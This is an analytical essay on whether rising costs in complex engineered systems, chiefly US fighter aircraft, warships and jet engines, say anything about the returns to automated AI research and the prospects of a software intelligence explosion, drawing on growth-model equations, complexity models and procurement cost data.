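# Cost escalation in complex engineered systems as evidence about the returns to automated AI research

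## What rising engineering costs could tell us about automated AI research

Cost escalation is the rise in a product's cost from one generation to the next, beyond general inflation. Military aircraft are the best-known case. In 1979 Norman Augustine, an official at the US Department of Defense, found that the price of a new American fighter had risen roughly tenfold every 20 years since 1910, and joked that in 2054 the entire defence budget would buy a single aircraft. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, extends the series to 2024 and finds that prices have kept rising. Augustine did not adjust for inflation, but RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) found that prices had risen faster than the usual inflation indices for every type of military aircraft, including trainers and cargo planes.

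One explanation is complexity. A new fighter has more parts than the old one and more links between them, and engineers have to make them all work together, so each improvement costs more than the last. If that holds for engineering in general, it should also hold for AI systems, which are complex too and have started to design their successors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that at the AI company Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

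Some researchers think automating AI research could lead to a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Better AI systems would do more research, which would produce better AI systems. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on whether each round of progress improves research ability enough to produce the next. A steep complexity penalty, meaning extra cost or time per unit of improvement because a system has more parts and links, would make an explosion much less likely.

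But some other complex products have not become more expensive. CSIS cites a 2009 study by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which found that cars and integrated circuits had improved enormously with almost no increase in cost. Complexity alone therefore can't explain why fighters became more expensive, and we can't simply assume that AI research will follow the same pattern.

### Escalation, overrun and the learning curve

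"Rising costs" can mean several things that have little to do with one another. The F-35, the current American stealth fighter, illustrates them well.

Escalation is the rise in cost from one generation of a system to the next. By CSIS's figures, the F-35 cost an average of $140 million when it entered service in 2016, while the Secretary of the Air Force estimated that the crewed fighter meant to follow it would cost $300 million.

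A cost overrun is the amount by which a project exceeds its own budget. The F-35 programme had a baseline of $233 billion in 2001, according to StrategyPage's *The Lightning II's GAO Blues*. The estimate for developing and buying all the planned aircraft is now $536.2 billion, up from $485.2 billion in the 2023 report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*. Over the same interval, the projected lifetime cost fell from $2.06 trillion to about $1.93 trillion, according to Breaking Defense (2026), so even within one programme the trend depends on which costs are counted.

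The learning curve, the fall in unit cost as a factory makes more units of the same design, works against cost escalation. The F-35A, the Air Force's version, cost more than $250 million apiece in the first production lot and $89.2 million by the eleventh, according to Air Data News' *F-35 program cost jumps US$51 billion as fighter prices rise again*, though the price has since risen.

So one programme ran far over budget while the price of each aircraft fell by nearly two-thirds, and its successor still looked set to cost twice as much. Over longer periods, too, prices can escalate without overruns getting worse. RAND research republished by DefenceTalk found no significant difference between decades in how much the development costs of major US weapons had grown five years after full development began, yet fighter prices climbed throughout. The escalation is therefore not due to planners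 getting worse at keeping to their budgets.

None of these figures measures the returns to research. An overrun is partly a forecasting error, since a planner who foresees a very high cost and budgets for it has no overrun. A learning curve tracks the falling cost of making an existing design, which can happen without anyone producing a better one. Escalation comes closer, but a unit price includes the labour, equipment and materials that go into each copy, and it isn't adjusted for what the buyer gets. If a new fighter costs twice as much as the old one but does the work of four, its price has escalated even though a given amount of air power now costs half as much.

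Returns to research depend directly on how much effort it takes to make the technology, say, twice as good, and on how that effort changes from one doubling to the next.

### The returns to research effort

Economists have a standard equation for this, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

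The symbols have the following meanings.

- A is the level of the technology. For AI software it usually means efficiency, the amount of useful work that a given quantity of computing yields.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises over time.
- R is the research effort going in at that moment.
- δ is a constant for how productive a unit of research effort is.
- λ stands for duplication. Researchers who work in parallel repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast; at λ = 0.5, only about 41% faster.
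- β stands for idea difficulty, or how quickly further progress gets harder as the technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the technology, δ R^λ / A^β. If research effort is constant and β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. A complexity penalty would show up mainly as a higher β, since each gain makes the system harder to improve again. It could also lower λ, if more links between the parts leave more researchers waiting for one another.

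The returns to research effort, r, combine the two exponents into the number of doublings of AI software efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative research effort. Effort is counted cumulatively because today's technology builds on all the work done so far. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, count 200 people working for a year as twice the input of 100 people working for a year. In the simplest version, given by Ho and Whitfill (2025) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, r is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. They also warn that attempts to measure r for AI have relied on flawed data and models.

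The technology (A) can grow at a steady rate only if A^β grows at the same pace as R^λ, where R is research effort. That happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as R, and this ratio is r. If research effort grows 10% a year and r is 0.5, the technology improves 5% a year.

In an ordinary industry, such as fighter aircraft, the product does not design its successor, so somebody has to find a larger budget. If AI research is fully automated, A feeds back into R. Chan and colleagues reason that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research capacity grows in proportion to A. Under that assumption, r = λ/β, and the loop accelerates exactly when r is above 1. Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 in the same cases.

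The condition is strong. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), research capacity per unit of computing may rise more or less than in proportion to A, which raises or lowers r accordingly. The paper adds a separate requirement that AI systems take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep those tasks from holding up everything else. Computing for experiments is another constraint. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) treats it as a fixed input, which reduces the effect of extra AI labour and so lowers r.

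The pace of software progress depends heavily on r. Suppose research is fully automated, hardware is fixed, no research effort is duplicated (so λ = 1), and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | about 511 years |
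| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | about 4.8 months | about 3.8 months | 3 months | about 2.2 years |

Ten doublings make software roughly a thousand times as efficient. They take about 500 years at r = 0.5 and a couple of years at r = 1.5. Duplication weakens the effect of r in both directions, but it does not change whether r is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden's general rule multiplies the exponent by a duplication term, p. With p = 0.5, the second doubling takes about 8.5 months at r = 0.5 and 5.3 months at r = 1.5.

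The bottom row becomes implausible after enough doublings. By the tenth, efficiency doubles in about three weeks, whereas long training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Ord's main argument concerns this gap. The equation treats feedback as instantaneous, but the loop has a generation time, which is the time from a better AI system to the next one it helps to build. Runaway growth of the kind in the bottom row requires that time to keep shrinking towards zero. Software will also approach physical limits at some point, and r will then fall below 1 whatever its value today.

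The equation implies that, to keep progress steady, research effort has to multiply by 2^(1/r) each time the technology doubles. That means four times the effort at r = 0.5, twice at r = 1, and about 1.6 times at r = 1.5. Effort rises in every case, including r = 1.5, where the loop accelerates. Chan and colleagues list computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as fields where a constant rate of progress has taken far more research labour over time, which is evidence that β is above zero but does not show that r is below 1. A record of rising costs is evidence against an intelligence explosion only if research effort more than doubled with each doubling of the technology, and only if whatever made it rise would also be present in AI research.

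### The complexity brake

An influential version of the argument from complexity contains no calculations. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011 as a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human abilities by about 2045, an event he called the singularity. Allen and Greaves (2011) argued that faster hardware only runs existing software faster, and that a singularity would need much smarter software. They thought nobody could write it without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, which was a very long way off. They also did not expect that understanding to grow exponentially, because breakthroughs come irregularly, and because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised the knowledge they need and the more complicated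 their theories become. They called this the complexity brake.

Kurzweil (2011) replied within about a week in *Kurzweil responds*. Allen and Greaves had said that exponential trends "work until they don't", and Kurzweil answered that this confused a single technique with the field it belongs to. Engineers did reach a point where they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, but the pressure to find a replacement grew as they approached that limit. He compared individual projects to molecules in a gas, which are unpredictable even though the gas as a whole obeys the laws of thermodynamics. He also thought Allen and Greaves had overstated how complicated the brain is. He argued that its design has to fit in the genome, which he estimated holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for some 100 trillion connections, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns.

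*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprinted long extracts from both sides, objected that Kurzweil believes all future problems will be solved because past ones were. That is a little unfair, but Kurzweil's case does have a real gap, because a smooth curve of improvement doesn't show how much effort went into it. If research budgets also grew exponentially, steady progress is what one would expect from a field with steeply diminishing returns.

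Allen and Greaves had no measure of effort either. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) makes roughly this criticism, arguing that without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, a qualitative claim that progress is slow cannot show that it is too slow to meet a particular date.

Allen and Greaves described a brake on human understanding of the brain, but AI has since advanced without that understanding, so their central premise no longer holds. Developers trained models on internet text and expert demonstrations, and later on the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers. These systems, built without a theory of cognition, now write most of the code at the companies that develop them. Kurzweil had noted in passing that much of AI had already progressed with little insight into how the brain does similar things, a remark that has held up better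 than most of the exchange.

The broader idea does not depend on the premise. In AI Impacts' summary, the brake applies to AI research as well as to neuroscience. In terms of the equation, the claim that a field needs ever more specialised knowledge as it advances means that β is high. That may be true of AI, but the 2011 arguments about brains and vacuum tubes cannot be used to estimate β.

Engineering records can provide some evidence about the returns to automated AI research if we know why costs rose. For military aircraft, RAND points to demand for stealth and lower weight, and to regulations that protect American industry, the environment and workers' health. CSIS adds mergers among defence contractors, contracts that reimburse a company's costs and pay a fee on top, and the way the Pentagon sets its requirements. An AI system that improves its own training code would avoid most of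 the causes CSIS adds, but it might not avoid the difficulty of making many parts work together. So for fighters, rockets, chip factories and software, we need to know which costs rose, what the extra spending bought, and what caused the increase.

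## Why designs with many linked parts improve slowly

Engineers who change one part of a complex design often have to change others to suit it, and some of those changes make things worse. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) uses a mathematical model of this problem to derive how fast a technology's cost should fall.

In the model, a design has n components, each with its own cost, and the total cost is the sum. Each component affects d components, counting itself. Designers improve the design by trial and error:

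1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep them all. Otherwise discard them all.

A second number, γ, measures how hard it is to improve a single component. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and the chance of drawing a cost below a small value c is proportional to c^γ, so a higher γ makes low costs rarer. At γ = 1, all costs are equally likely.

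When γ = 1, a new draw has a 1 in 10 chance of beating an unlinked component that costs 0.1, and a 1 in 20 chance once the cost has fallen to 0.05. Three linked components are redrawn together, so their total cost has to fall. The chance that three draws add up to less than 0.3 is about 1 in 222, and for 0.15 it is about 1 in 1,778. Halving the cost therefore halves the chance of the next improvement for the unlinked component, but cuts it to one-eighth for the group of three.

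After a large number of attempts t, cost falls in proportion to t^(−1/(γd)), where d reflects the links between components and γ the difficulty of improving each one. Halving the cost therefore takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts in total. With γ = 1, that means twice as many at d = 1 and eight times as many at d = 3. A design with more components takes longer to start improving, but the number of components does not affect the exponent.

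In real designs, some components have more links than others. A component can improve when designers pick it or when they pick another component that affects it, and the easier route determines how fast it improves in the long run. The slowest component eventually accounts for most of the cost, so it determines how fast the whole design improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components. When four components tied for slowest, cost fell fairly steadily. When one component was slowest, cost stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply when an attempt to improve that component succeeded.

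### From links to the returns to research

McNerney and colleagues do not discuss research that speeds itself up, so the step from their exponent to r is an inference. Let the level of the technology, A, be 1 divided by cost, so that halving the cost doubles A. If designers make R attempts per unit of time, and K is a constant, their equation becomes

dA/dt = K R A^(1−γd)

This is the standard equation for research with λ = 1 and β = γd, so r = 1/(γd). Idea difficulty (β) is then the number of linked components (d) multiplied by the difficulty of improving one of them (γ).

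Now suppose a better design speeds up attempts proportionally, as in fully automated AI research. With γ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Linked components (d) | Total attempts needed to halve cost | r | Time for each doubling of A, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | the same |
| 2 | 4 times | 1/2 | 2 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 1/3 | 4 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 1/5 | 16 times |

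At d = 3, if the first doubling takes six months, the second takes two years and the third takes eight.

The loop accelerates only if γd is below 1. Every component affects at least itself, so d is at least 1. γ therefore has to be below 1, which means that very cheap versions of a component are common. At γ = 0.25, even a design with d = 3 has an r of 1.33.

Both γ and d are hard to estimate. McNerney and colleagues concede that γ is difficult to measure on its own, because it reflects both the problem and the skill of the inventors. The value of d depends on how finely one divides the design, since a map of a car's main systems shows different links from a map of its individual parts. A typical learning curve, in which cost falls by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, fits γd = 3. But this does not mean that r is 1/3, because a learning curve relates cost to units produced,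 not to attempts at improvement.

Some evidence supports the direction of the effect. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether technologies improve more slowly when a change to one component affects others, and concluded that they do. They also note that performance in many fields improves exponentially over time. This is compatible with the model, in which cost falls exponentially over time if the number of attempts grows exponentially.

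### A designer who gets better

The designer in the model learns nothing from earlier attempts, so later attempts are no better informed than the first. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better by using science and past designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) makes the related criticism that such models leave out the exchange between science and technology.

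How much this matters depends on the kind of advantage the designer has. Suppose a designer can rule out most bad ideas beforehand and needs one trial where random search needs eight. At γd = 3, this designer reaches half the cost that random search would reach with the same number of trials, but halving the cost again still takes eight times as many trials. A fixed advantage therefore makes progress happen earlier without changing r.

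The result changes much more if attempts start from the current design, an extension that McNerney and colleagues suggest. If each attempt raises or lowers costs by a random percentage, success does not become less likely as costs fall, so cost falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Links between parts slow progress only by a constant factor. This corresponds to β = 0 in the standard equation. The history of other fields suggests that β is higher, so real research probably lies between these two cases.

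A self-improving AI might have an advantage that grows as the design improves. In 2011, after MIT publicised the model, users of the forum LessWrong discussed this possibility in a thread called *The greater a technology’s complexity, the more slowly it improves?* The original poster asked whether greater intelligence also shortens the distance between discoveries, and quoted the economist Robin Hanson's comparison between minds and cities.

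Hanson compared minds to cities in *Is The City-ularity Near?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised. Nobody fully understands why that organisation works, and much of it dates from the age of horses and typewriters, yet nobody expects a theorist to discover the principle of cities and build one vastly better than all the rest. Cities work because people got a great many details right, and a planner who starts from scratch has to know in advance which changes are good. Hanson thought the same was true of minds, whose parts also depend on one another in intricate ways.

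This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion caused by a single brilliant redesign, but a much weaker one against an explosion made up of small gains, because gradual improvements can still arrive faster and faster.

One commenter replied that in Hanson's cases the same human brains take on ever harder problems, whereas an AI's brain grows along with the complexity. Another answered that enlarging the brain is itself a complicated problem. Both points are correct. In the model, if γd = 3, effective attempts have to increase eightfold with each doubling of software efficiency just to keep the pace constant. Doubled efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, which provides a factor of two. The remaining factor of four has to come from better judgement about what to try, at every doubling. Nobody in the thread offered evidence on whether judgement would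 keep improving that much.

### Modular design

Another commenter asked how far designers could avoid the slowdown through modularity. A modular design groups its components so that most links are within groups, and the few between groups usually go through a fixed interface. Engineers can then rework one module without disturbing the rest.

McNerney and colleagues hold the links fixed, although they say that improvements often come from rearranging them. Rearranging the links could have a very large effect. If 12 components all affect one another and γ = 1, the total number of attempts must grow by a factor of 4,096 to halve the cost, and r is 1/12. If engineers can split the design into four independent modules of three components each, the factor falls to eight and r rises to 1/3.

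Dobson (2014), in *Cost Prediction via Quantitative Analysis of Complexity in U.S. Navy Shipbuilding*, cites an example from George Low, who led NASA's Apollo programme. Only 100 wires connected the Saturn rocket to the Apollo spacecraft, so one person could understand the whole interface. Low guessed that ten times as many wires would have required a hundred or even a thousand times as many people.

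Engineers can't always limit the number of links, because better performance may require more of them. Sinha and de Weck (2013), in *Structural Complexity Quantification for Engineered Complex Systems*, compared an older jet engine with a newer geared turbofan, a type that promises lower fuel use and less noise. The newer engine has 73 components, up from 69, but 361 connections, up from 269. Even very simple components can matter a great deal in such a network. They calculated that removing an air buffer cooler could affect the whole system more than removing the high-pressure turbine rotor.

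Module boundaries can also hide problems. Boeing outsourced 70% of the design and manufacturing of its 787 airliner, and Sinha and de Weck argue that this left it with a clear view of the main modules but not of their contents. The first aircraft entered service about three years late.

### How effort grows with complexity

To compare the engines, Sinha and de Weck used a formula for structural complexity:

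C = C1 + C2 × C3

C1 is the total complexity of the individual components, and C2 is the total complexity of the connections between them. C3 measures how the connections are arranged. To calculate it, one makes a table with a 1 wherever two components connect and a 0 everywhere else, adds up the table's singular values (a quantity from matrix algebra) and divides by the number of components. The sum before dividing, called graph energy, is 4.9 for a hub with six parts attached to it and 6.83 for a branching tree with the same number of parts and links. By this formula, the geared turbofan is 40% more complex than the older engine, though it has only 6% more components.

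Sinha and de Weck then tested whether complexity predicts effort. They gave people ball-and-stick chemistry kits and pictures of molecules, and timed how long each molecule took to build, including fixing mistakes. In a pilot with eight people and five structures, build time grew as complexity to the power of 1.51. The full experiment, which de Weck (2016) described in the lecture *When is complex too complex?*, had 17 people and 12 molecules of between 3 and 46 atoms, and gave an exponent of 1.48. At that rate, doubling the complexity multiplies the build time by about 2.8. Some people did much better than others because they could spot modules in the structure. Build times also varied more for the complex molecules (Sinha and de Weck, 2016, *Empirical Validation of Structural Complexity Metric and Complexity Management for Engineering Systems*).

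A newer experiment did not find the same steep rise. In *Measuring Complexity at the Requirements Stage*, Vierlboeck, Pugliese and colleagues (2026) had 23 people each assemble ten virtual molecules. Assembly time rose roughly in a straight line with graph energy. A straight-line fit explained 61% of the variation, and a curved fit explained 62%. They attribute the disagreement with the earlier result to their different set-up, which gave components and connections their own complexity weights. The steepness of the rise may therefore depend on how one measures complexity. Both experiments suggest that the arrangement of links matters. In the newer one, the share of possible connections that a structure used did not predict its assembly time.

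Neither exponent measures r, because the participants copied a finished design, whereas researchers have to find a better one, and because r also depends on how much the extra complexity improves performance. As a rough inference, suppose the effort to develop each new generation grows as C^1.48. Then r is about 0.68 if performance rises in proportion to complexity, and about 1.35 if it rises with the square of complexity. De Weck's own model of product design is less favorable than either case, because performance levels off as complexity grows while development cost keeps climbing, so past some point a more complex product is worse value.

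Dobson, a naval officer studying at MIT, applied the formula to equipment on the US Navy's Arleigh Burke destroyers and found a much steeper relationship. His best fit for the cost of one unit, in millions of dollars, was 23.1 × e^(0.015C), where C is complexity. Each extra point of complexity adds about 1.5% to the cost, so the cost doubles about every 46 points.

The fit uses five data points, which Dobson acknowledges is too few for sweeping conclusions. A power law also fitted the data reasonably well. The most expensive data point is a new radar that was still in development, and Dobson calculated its unit cost of $544 million by dividing an early $1.6 billion contract by three ships.

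Two of the other points are for the same type of gearbox from different suppliers. In 2013 dollars, General Electric's cost $6.85 million each and Philadelphia Gear's cost $13.4 million. General Electric had made 40 gearboxes, while Philadelphia Gear had a contract for six and inherited drawings that were missing information. Dobson's complexity score includes a rating for the maturity of the technology, which was 9 out of 9 for General Electric and 5 for Philadelphia Gear. Both companies were building to the same design, so Philadelphia Gear's higher price probably reflects lost know-how and a short production run.

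## Fighter aircraft: unit costs since the 1940s

The best-known form of Augustine's law is that the price of a new American fighter quadruples every ten years. That is about 15% a year, slightly faster than the tenfold rise every 20 years that CSIS gives. Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine's Law*, inferred from Augustine's charts that he assumed annual growth of 2.5% in the US defence budget and 5.5% in the economy. On those assumptions, one fighter would cost the entire defence budget, about $800 billion, in 2054, and the entire annual output of the American economy, $3.6 quadrillion, by 2114.

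Augustine wrote that unit cost followed time more closely than it followed speed, weight or manoeuvrability, because engineers crammed whatever new technology had made possible into each generation of aircraft.

The calculation has several flaws. Augustine did not adjust the prices for general inflation, and American consumer prices rose about 26-fold between 1913 and 2019. *Aircraft Cost Growth and Development Program Length* (Eskew, 2000) points out that he also ignored how many aircraft each programme built, in total and per year. A factory with a small order gets less practice at building the aircraft and spreads its overheads over fewer of them, so shrinking orders could raise unit cost even if the design stayed the same. Johnstone adds that Augustine never defined "unit cost", which may or may not include spare parts, support equipment and a share of development costs.

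### Costs after inflation and learning

Johnstone tested the law on 23 American fighter and attack aircraft that entered service between 1949 and 2016. He compared the flyaway cost, in 2018 dollars, of the 100th aircraft of each type, so that every design was at the same point on its learning curve. Flyaway cost covers the airframe, engine, electronics and weapons, but not spare parts or support.

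The trend line rises from $2 million in 1949 to $134 million in 2019, or 6.6% a year above inflation. Fighters also became heavier, which made them more expensive to build, but cost per pound still rose 4.4% a year, from $198 to $4,087. Both rates are much lower than Augustine's 15%.

Johnstone then sorted the aircraft into generations and estimated what a fighter of each generation would cost if it weighed 30,000 pounds empty. The multipliers printed in his equation do not match his regression coefficients, but his dollar estimates do.

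| Generation | Example | Average year of entry into service | Cost at 30,000 pounds (2018 dollars) | Average performance score | Aircraft built per year, around the 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F-86 | 1950 | $12.0 million | 3.9 | 510 |
| 2 | F-104 | 1957 | $21.2 million | 9.6 | 125 |
| 3 | F-4 | 1965 | $27.4 million | 13.4 | 110 |
| 4 | F-16 | 1977 | $50.7 million | 20.2 | 78 |
| 4.5 | F/A-18E/F | 1999 | $80.3 million | no score | 39 |
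| 5 | F-35A | 2011 | $113.2 million | no score | 33 |

Cost rises by an average of 57% per generation. The figures for recent generations are rough, because generation 4.5 contains one aircraft and the fifth generation only two. Johnstone's 95% confidence interval for the cost of a fifth-generation fighter is 4.6 to 19.5 times the cost of a first-generation fighter of the same weight.

Escalation also slowed. By these estimates, real cost at constant weight rose about 5.5% a year between the first and fourth generations and 2.4% a year between the fourth and fifth. New generations came less often, but the cost increase from one to the next did not become noticeably smaller. The second and third generations each arrived within eight years of the one before, whereas the fifth arrived 34 years after the fourth.

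Augustine's projection implied a price of $6.24 billion per aircraft in 2019, but the actual price was $146 million. His forecast for the economy was only 7% too high, so the error was in his forecast of aircraft prices. Johnstone estimates that fighter prices have risen about 4% a year since 1980. He describes that rate in his conclusion as excluding inflation, but he calculated it from nominal prices, and he estimates that general inflation accounted for about two-thirds of the 4%.

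If fighter costs had followed Augustine's original trend, a fighter would have cost about $4 billion in 2016, roughly 30 times the price of an F-35. Augustine nevertheless told an interviewer that year that his law was "right on track".

### What buyers got for the money

Over the first four generations, performance seems to have risen slightly faster than price. The cost of a 30,000-pound fighter rose by a factor of 4.2, from $12.0 million to $50.7 million, while the average performance score rose by a factor of 5.2, from 3.9 to 20.2.

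The score comes from a 1980 study by TASC, an American analysis firm. It combines payload, range, speed, manoeuvrability, navigation, survivability and the ability to find and engage targets. The F-4B, a 1960s fighter, scores 10, so an aircraft that scores 20 is rated equal to two F-4Bs on the same mission. Johnstone found that a straight line relating cost to score accounts for 85% of the variation in cost, which contradicts Augustine's claim that technical improvements do not explain the prices.

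These figures imply that a dollar bought about 23% more performance in the fourth generation than in the first, but they aren't fully comparable. The cost figures hold weight constant, while the scores are for the real aircraft, which got heavier as well as better. At Johnstone's overall rate of 6.6% a year, the price of an actual fighter would have risen by a factor of about 5.6 over the same 27 years, slightly more than the score. In *The Dangerous Dive in Aircraft Production* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1986), Gansler, a former Pentagon official who was by then a vice president at TASC, similarly put real cost growth at about 7% a year and performance growth at 5% to 6%.

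The favourable result also depends entirely on the step from the first generation to the second, when fighters gained radar, guided missiles and supersonic speed. From the second generation to the fourth, cost at constant weight rose by a factor of 2.4 and the score by a factor of 2.1. From the third to the fourth alone, cost rose 85% and the score 51%. We would expect this pattern if each improvement were harder than the last, but averages for four generations are too little data to establish that.

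The score itself is a judgement, and Gansler says that analysts often built such measures from detailed interviews with pilots. The conclusion can also reverse depending on how one weighs numbers against quality. In TASC's score, the two are interchangeable. Frederick Lanchester, a British military theorist, thought that a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If he was right, and strength grows only in proportion to the quality of each aircraft, spending a fixed budget on fourth-generation fighters instead of first-generation ones buys 4.2 times fewer aircraft and a force less than a third as strong.

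Flyaway cost also leaves out development, so nobody can calculate the returns to research effort (r) from these figures. Any estimate would depend heavily on how progress is defined. Performance per aircraft rose fivefold in 27 years, but performance per dollar hardly changed, and by that second measure decades of fighter research look like a very poor investment. AI software efficiency is closer to performance per dollar.

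But air forces wanted aircraft that could beat the enemy's best, rather than the most performance per dollar, and they paid heavily for small advantages. Gansler estimated that the last few percent of performance often added 30% to 50% to a weapon's cost. The trend in unit costs might have been very different if air forces had asked engineers for the cheapest adequate fighter.

### Smaller orders and longer development

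Factories built an average of 510 first-generation fighters a year around the time of the 100th aircraft, compared with 33 a year for the fifth generation. How much the slower production explains the higher prices is disputed.

Eskew tried to separate the effect of production rate on cost from that of the aircraft itself, using 17 fighter and attack aircraft first delivered between 1950 and 1980. Real cost rose 5% a year, or 3.3% after accounting for weight, top speed and production rate. Doubling the production rate was associated with a fall of roughly 25% in unit cost. On that estimate, a drop from 510 aircraft a year to 33 would by itself nearly triple the unit cost. This would leave a factor of about 3.2 to explain in Johnstone's 9.4-fold increase.

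This assumes that small orders make aircraft expensive, but the causation may also run the other way. Johnstone thinks it more plausible that high prices forced the services to buy fewer fighters, or that better fighters let them manage with fewer. Erwin (2008), in *Customers Blamed for Military Aircraft Sticker Shock*, reports that the RAND study of aircraft costs undercut the common explanation that prices rose because the Pentagon ordered fewer aircraft.

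Politics also affected orders. The Pentagon bought 193 fighters in 1975, 300 in 1985 during the Reagan build-up and 24 in 1995 after the Cold War, according to *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes*, a Military.com article on the RAND study. Prices did not swing like that, so other factors must have driven much of the change in orders. Higher prices probably reduce orders, and smaller orders probably raise prices.

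A study at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre that advises the Pentagon, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of advanced technology on cost from that of small production runs. In *Using Cost Estimating Relationships to Develop A Price Index for Tactical Aircraft*, Horowitz, Harmon and Levine (2014) estimated how much more a fighter costs because it belongs to the fifth generation, with its stealth and networked electronics. The premium was 11% when their model included production numbers and 85% when it did not. They rejected the higher figure because it was far above an earlier estimate of the cost of stealth. Governments buy the most advanced aircraft in small numbers, so a small change in method can change which cause most of the extra cost is attributed to.

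Development has also become slower. Augustine had claimed that the time to design and build an aircraft stayed virtually unchanged for 40 years. Johnstone found that this fitted the data until the early 1980s, but the three newest designs, the F/A-18E/F, F-22 and F-35A, all took much longer. Differences in unit cost account for 82% of the variation in development time with those three included and 24% without them, so the relationship depends heavily on these designs.

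Budget cuts after the Cold War explain part of the F-22's delay, since the Pentagon rescheduled the programme four times. Its engineers also struggled with stealth, a new engine and integrating its electronics. The F/A-18E/F's long development is harder to explain. By Eskew's count it took 137 months from the start of the programme to the first delivery, although Johnstone describes it as a derivative design with most of its electronics taken from its predecessor. Starting from existing technology usually shortens development. Eskew estimated that it saved about 33 months each for the F-100 and the F-14, which took its engines and electronics from a cancelled aircraft. Weapons programmes in general have also slowed, for reasons that the Pentagon's head of purchasing called "not obvious" in 2013.

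In a research loop, longer development times mean more time between generations. Even if each new fighter had been worth its price, the wait for the next one would have kept growing.

### Why prices rose

Improvements in the aircraft, at least by the usual measures, account for only part of the increase. Horowitz and colleagues tracked the price of a fighter whose weight, top speed, share of advanced materials, generation and ability to land vertically all stayed the same. From 1973 to the early 2010s that price rose 5.9% to 6.7% a year, depending on the model, or 2% to 3% after subtracting general inflation of 3.7%.

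Planners who overlook this get their budgets wrong. Using information available when full development of the F-35 began in 2001, Harmon and Horowitz calculated in *The Role of Inflation and Price Escalation Adjustments* (2016) that a forecast based on general inflation would have underestimated the programme's cost by 30%.

The extra 2% to 3% could come from more expensive materials and labour, less efficient production, or improvements that the model does not measure. RAND's 2008 study of aircraft costs helps narrow this down. It separates economy-driven causes, such as wages and material prices, which the armed services cannot control, from customer-driven causes, such as the performance the services ask for.

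On the economy side, Erwin reports that labour costs grew only slightly faster than inflation. Materials and equipment costs rose roughly in line with inflation, except for specialty metals and avionics (the aircraft's electronics). Materials and equipment grew from 45% of an aircraft's cost in 1970 to 62% in the late 2000s, but largely because manufacturers outsourced more of the work.

RAND attributed most of the cost growth to customers' demands. According to *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes*, the F-16 of the 1970s had 15 subsystems and software managed 40% of its functions, while the F-35 has 130 subsystems and software manages more than 90%. Fifteen subsystems can form 105 pairs, and 130 can form 8,385. Engineers connect only some of those pairs, but integration work can still grow much faster than the number of subsystems. None of IDA's quality measures counts subsystems or software,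 so some of the price increase IDA found at constant quality may have paid for more complex electronics.

This still does not prove a complexity penalty. RAND counted an aircraft's performance characteristics and airframe materials as part of its complexity, and a service that pays more for a stealthier aircraft is partly paying for the stealth itself. RAND's evidence shows that customers chose more demanding aircraft, but not how much of the added cost of each improvement came from having more links between the aircraft's parts.

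RAND had reached a similar conclusion about warships in 2006. Defense Industry Daily's *Why Are US Shipbuilding Costs Rising?* reproduces the study's summary, which reports that costs rose faster than inflation for amphibious ships, surface combatants, attack submarines and aircraft carriers. RAND suggested limiting the growth in features and requirements, but acknowledged that the Navy understandably wants better technology than its rivals have. A reworded blog copy of the RAND brief, *Literature Review on Cost Reduction in Us Naval Shipbuilding* (2022), puts real cost growth at just under 3% to just over 6% a year, depending on the type of ship, and adds that British warship costs rose at similar rates.

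American procurement may well have made the escalation in fighter costs worse, but it can't be the main cause, because other countries shared the trend. Gansler found that the unit costs of other NATO countries' fighters rose at about the same 7% a year as those of American ones, and that Soviet costs seemed to follow a similar path, as far as anyone could estimate. CSIS partly blames American procurement, including mergers among contractors, but the big wave of mergers came in the 1990s, after the fastest escalation.

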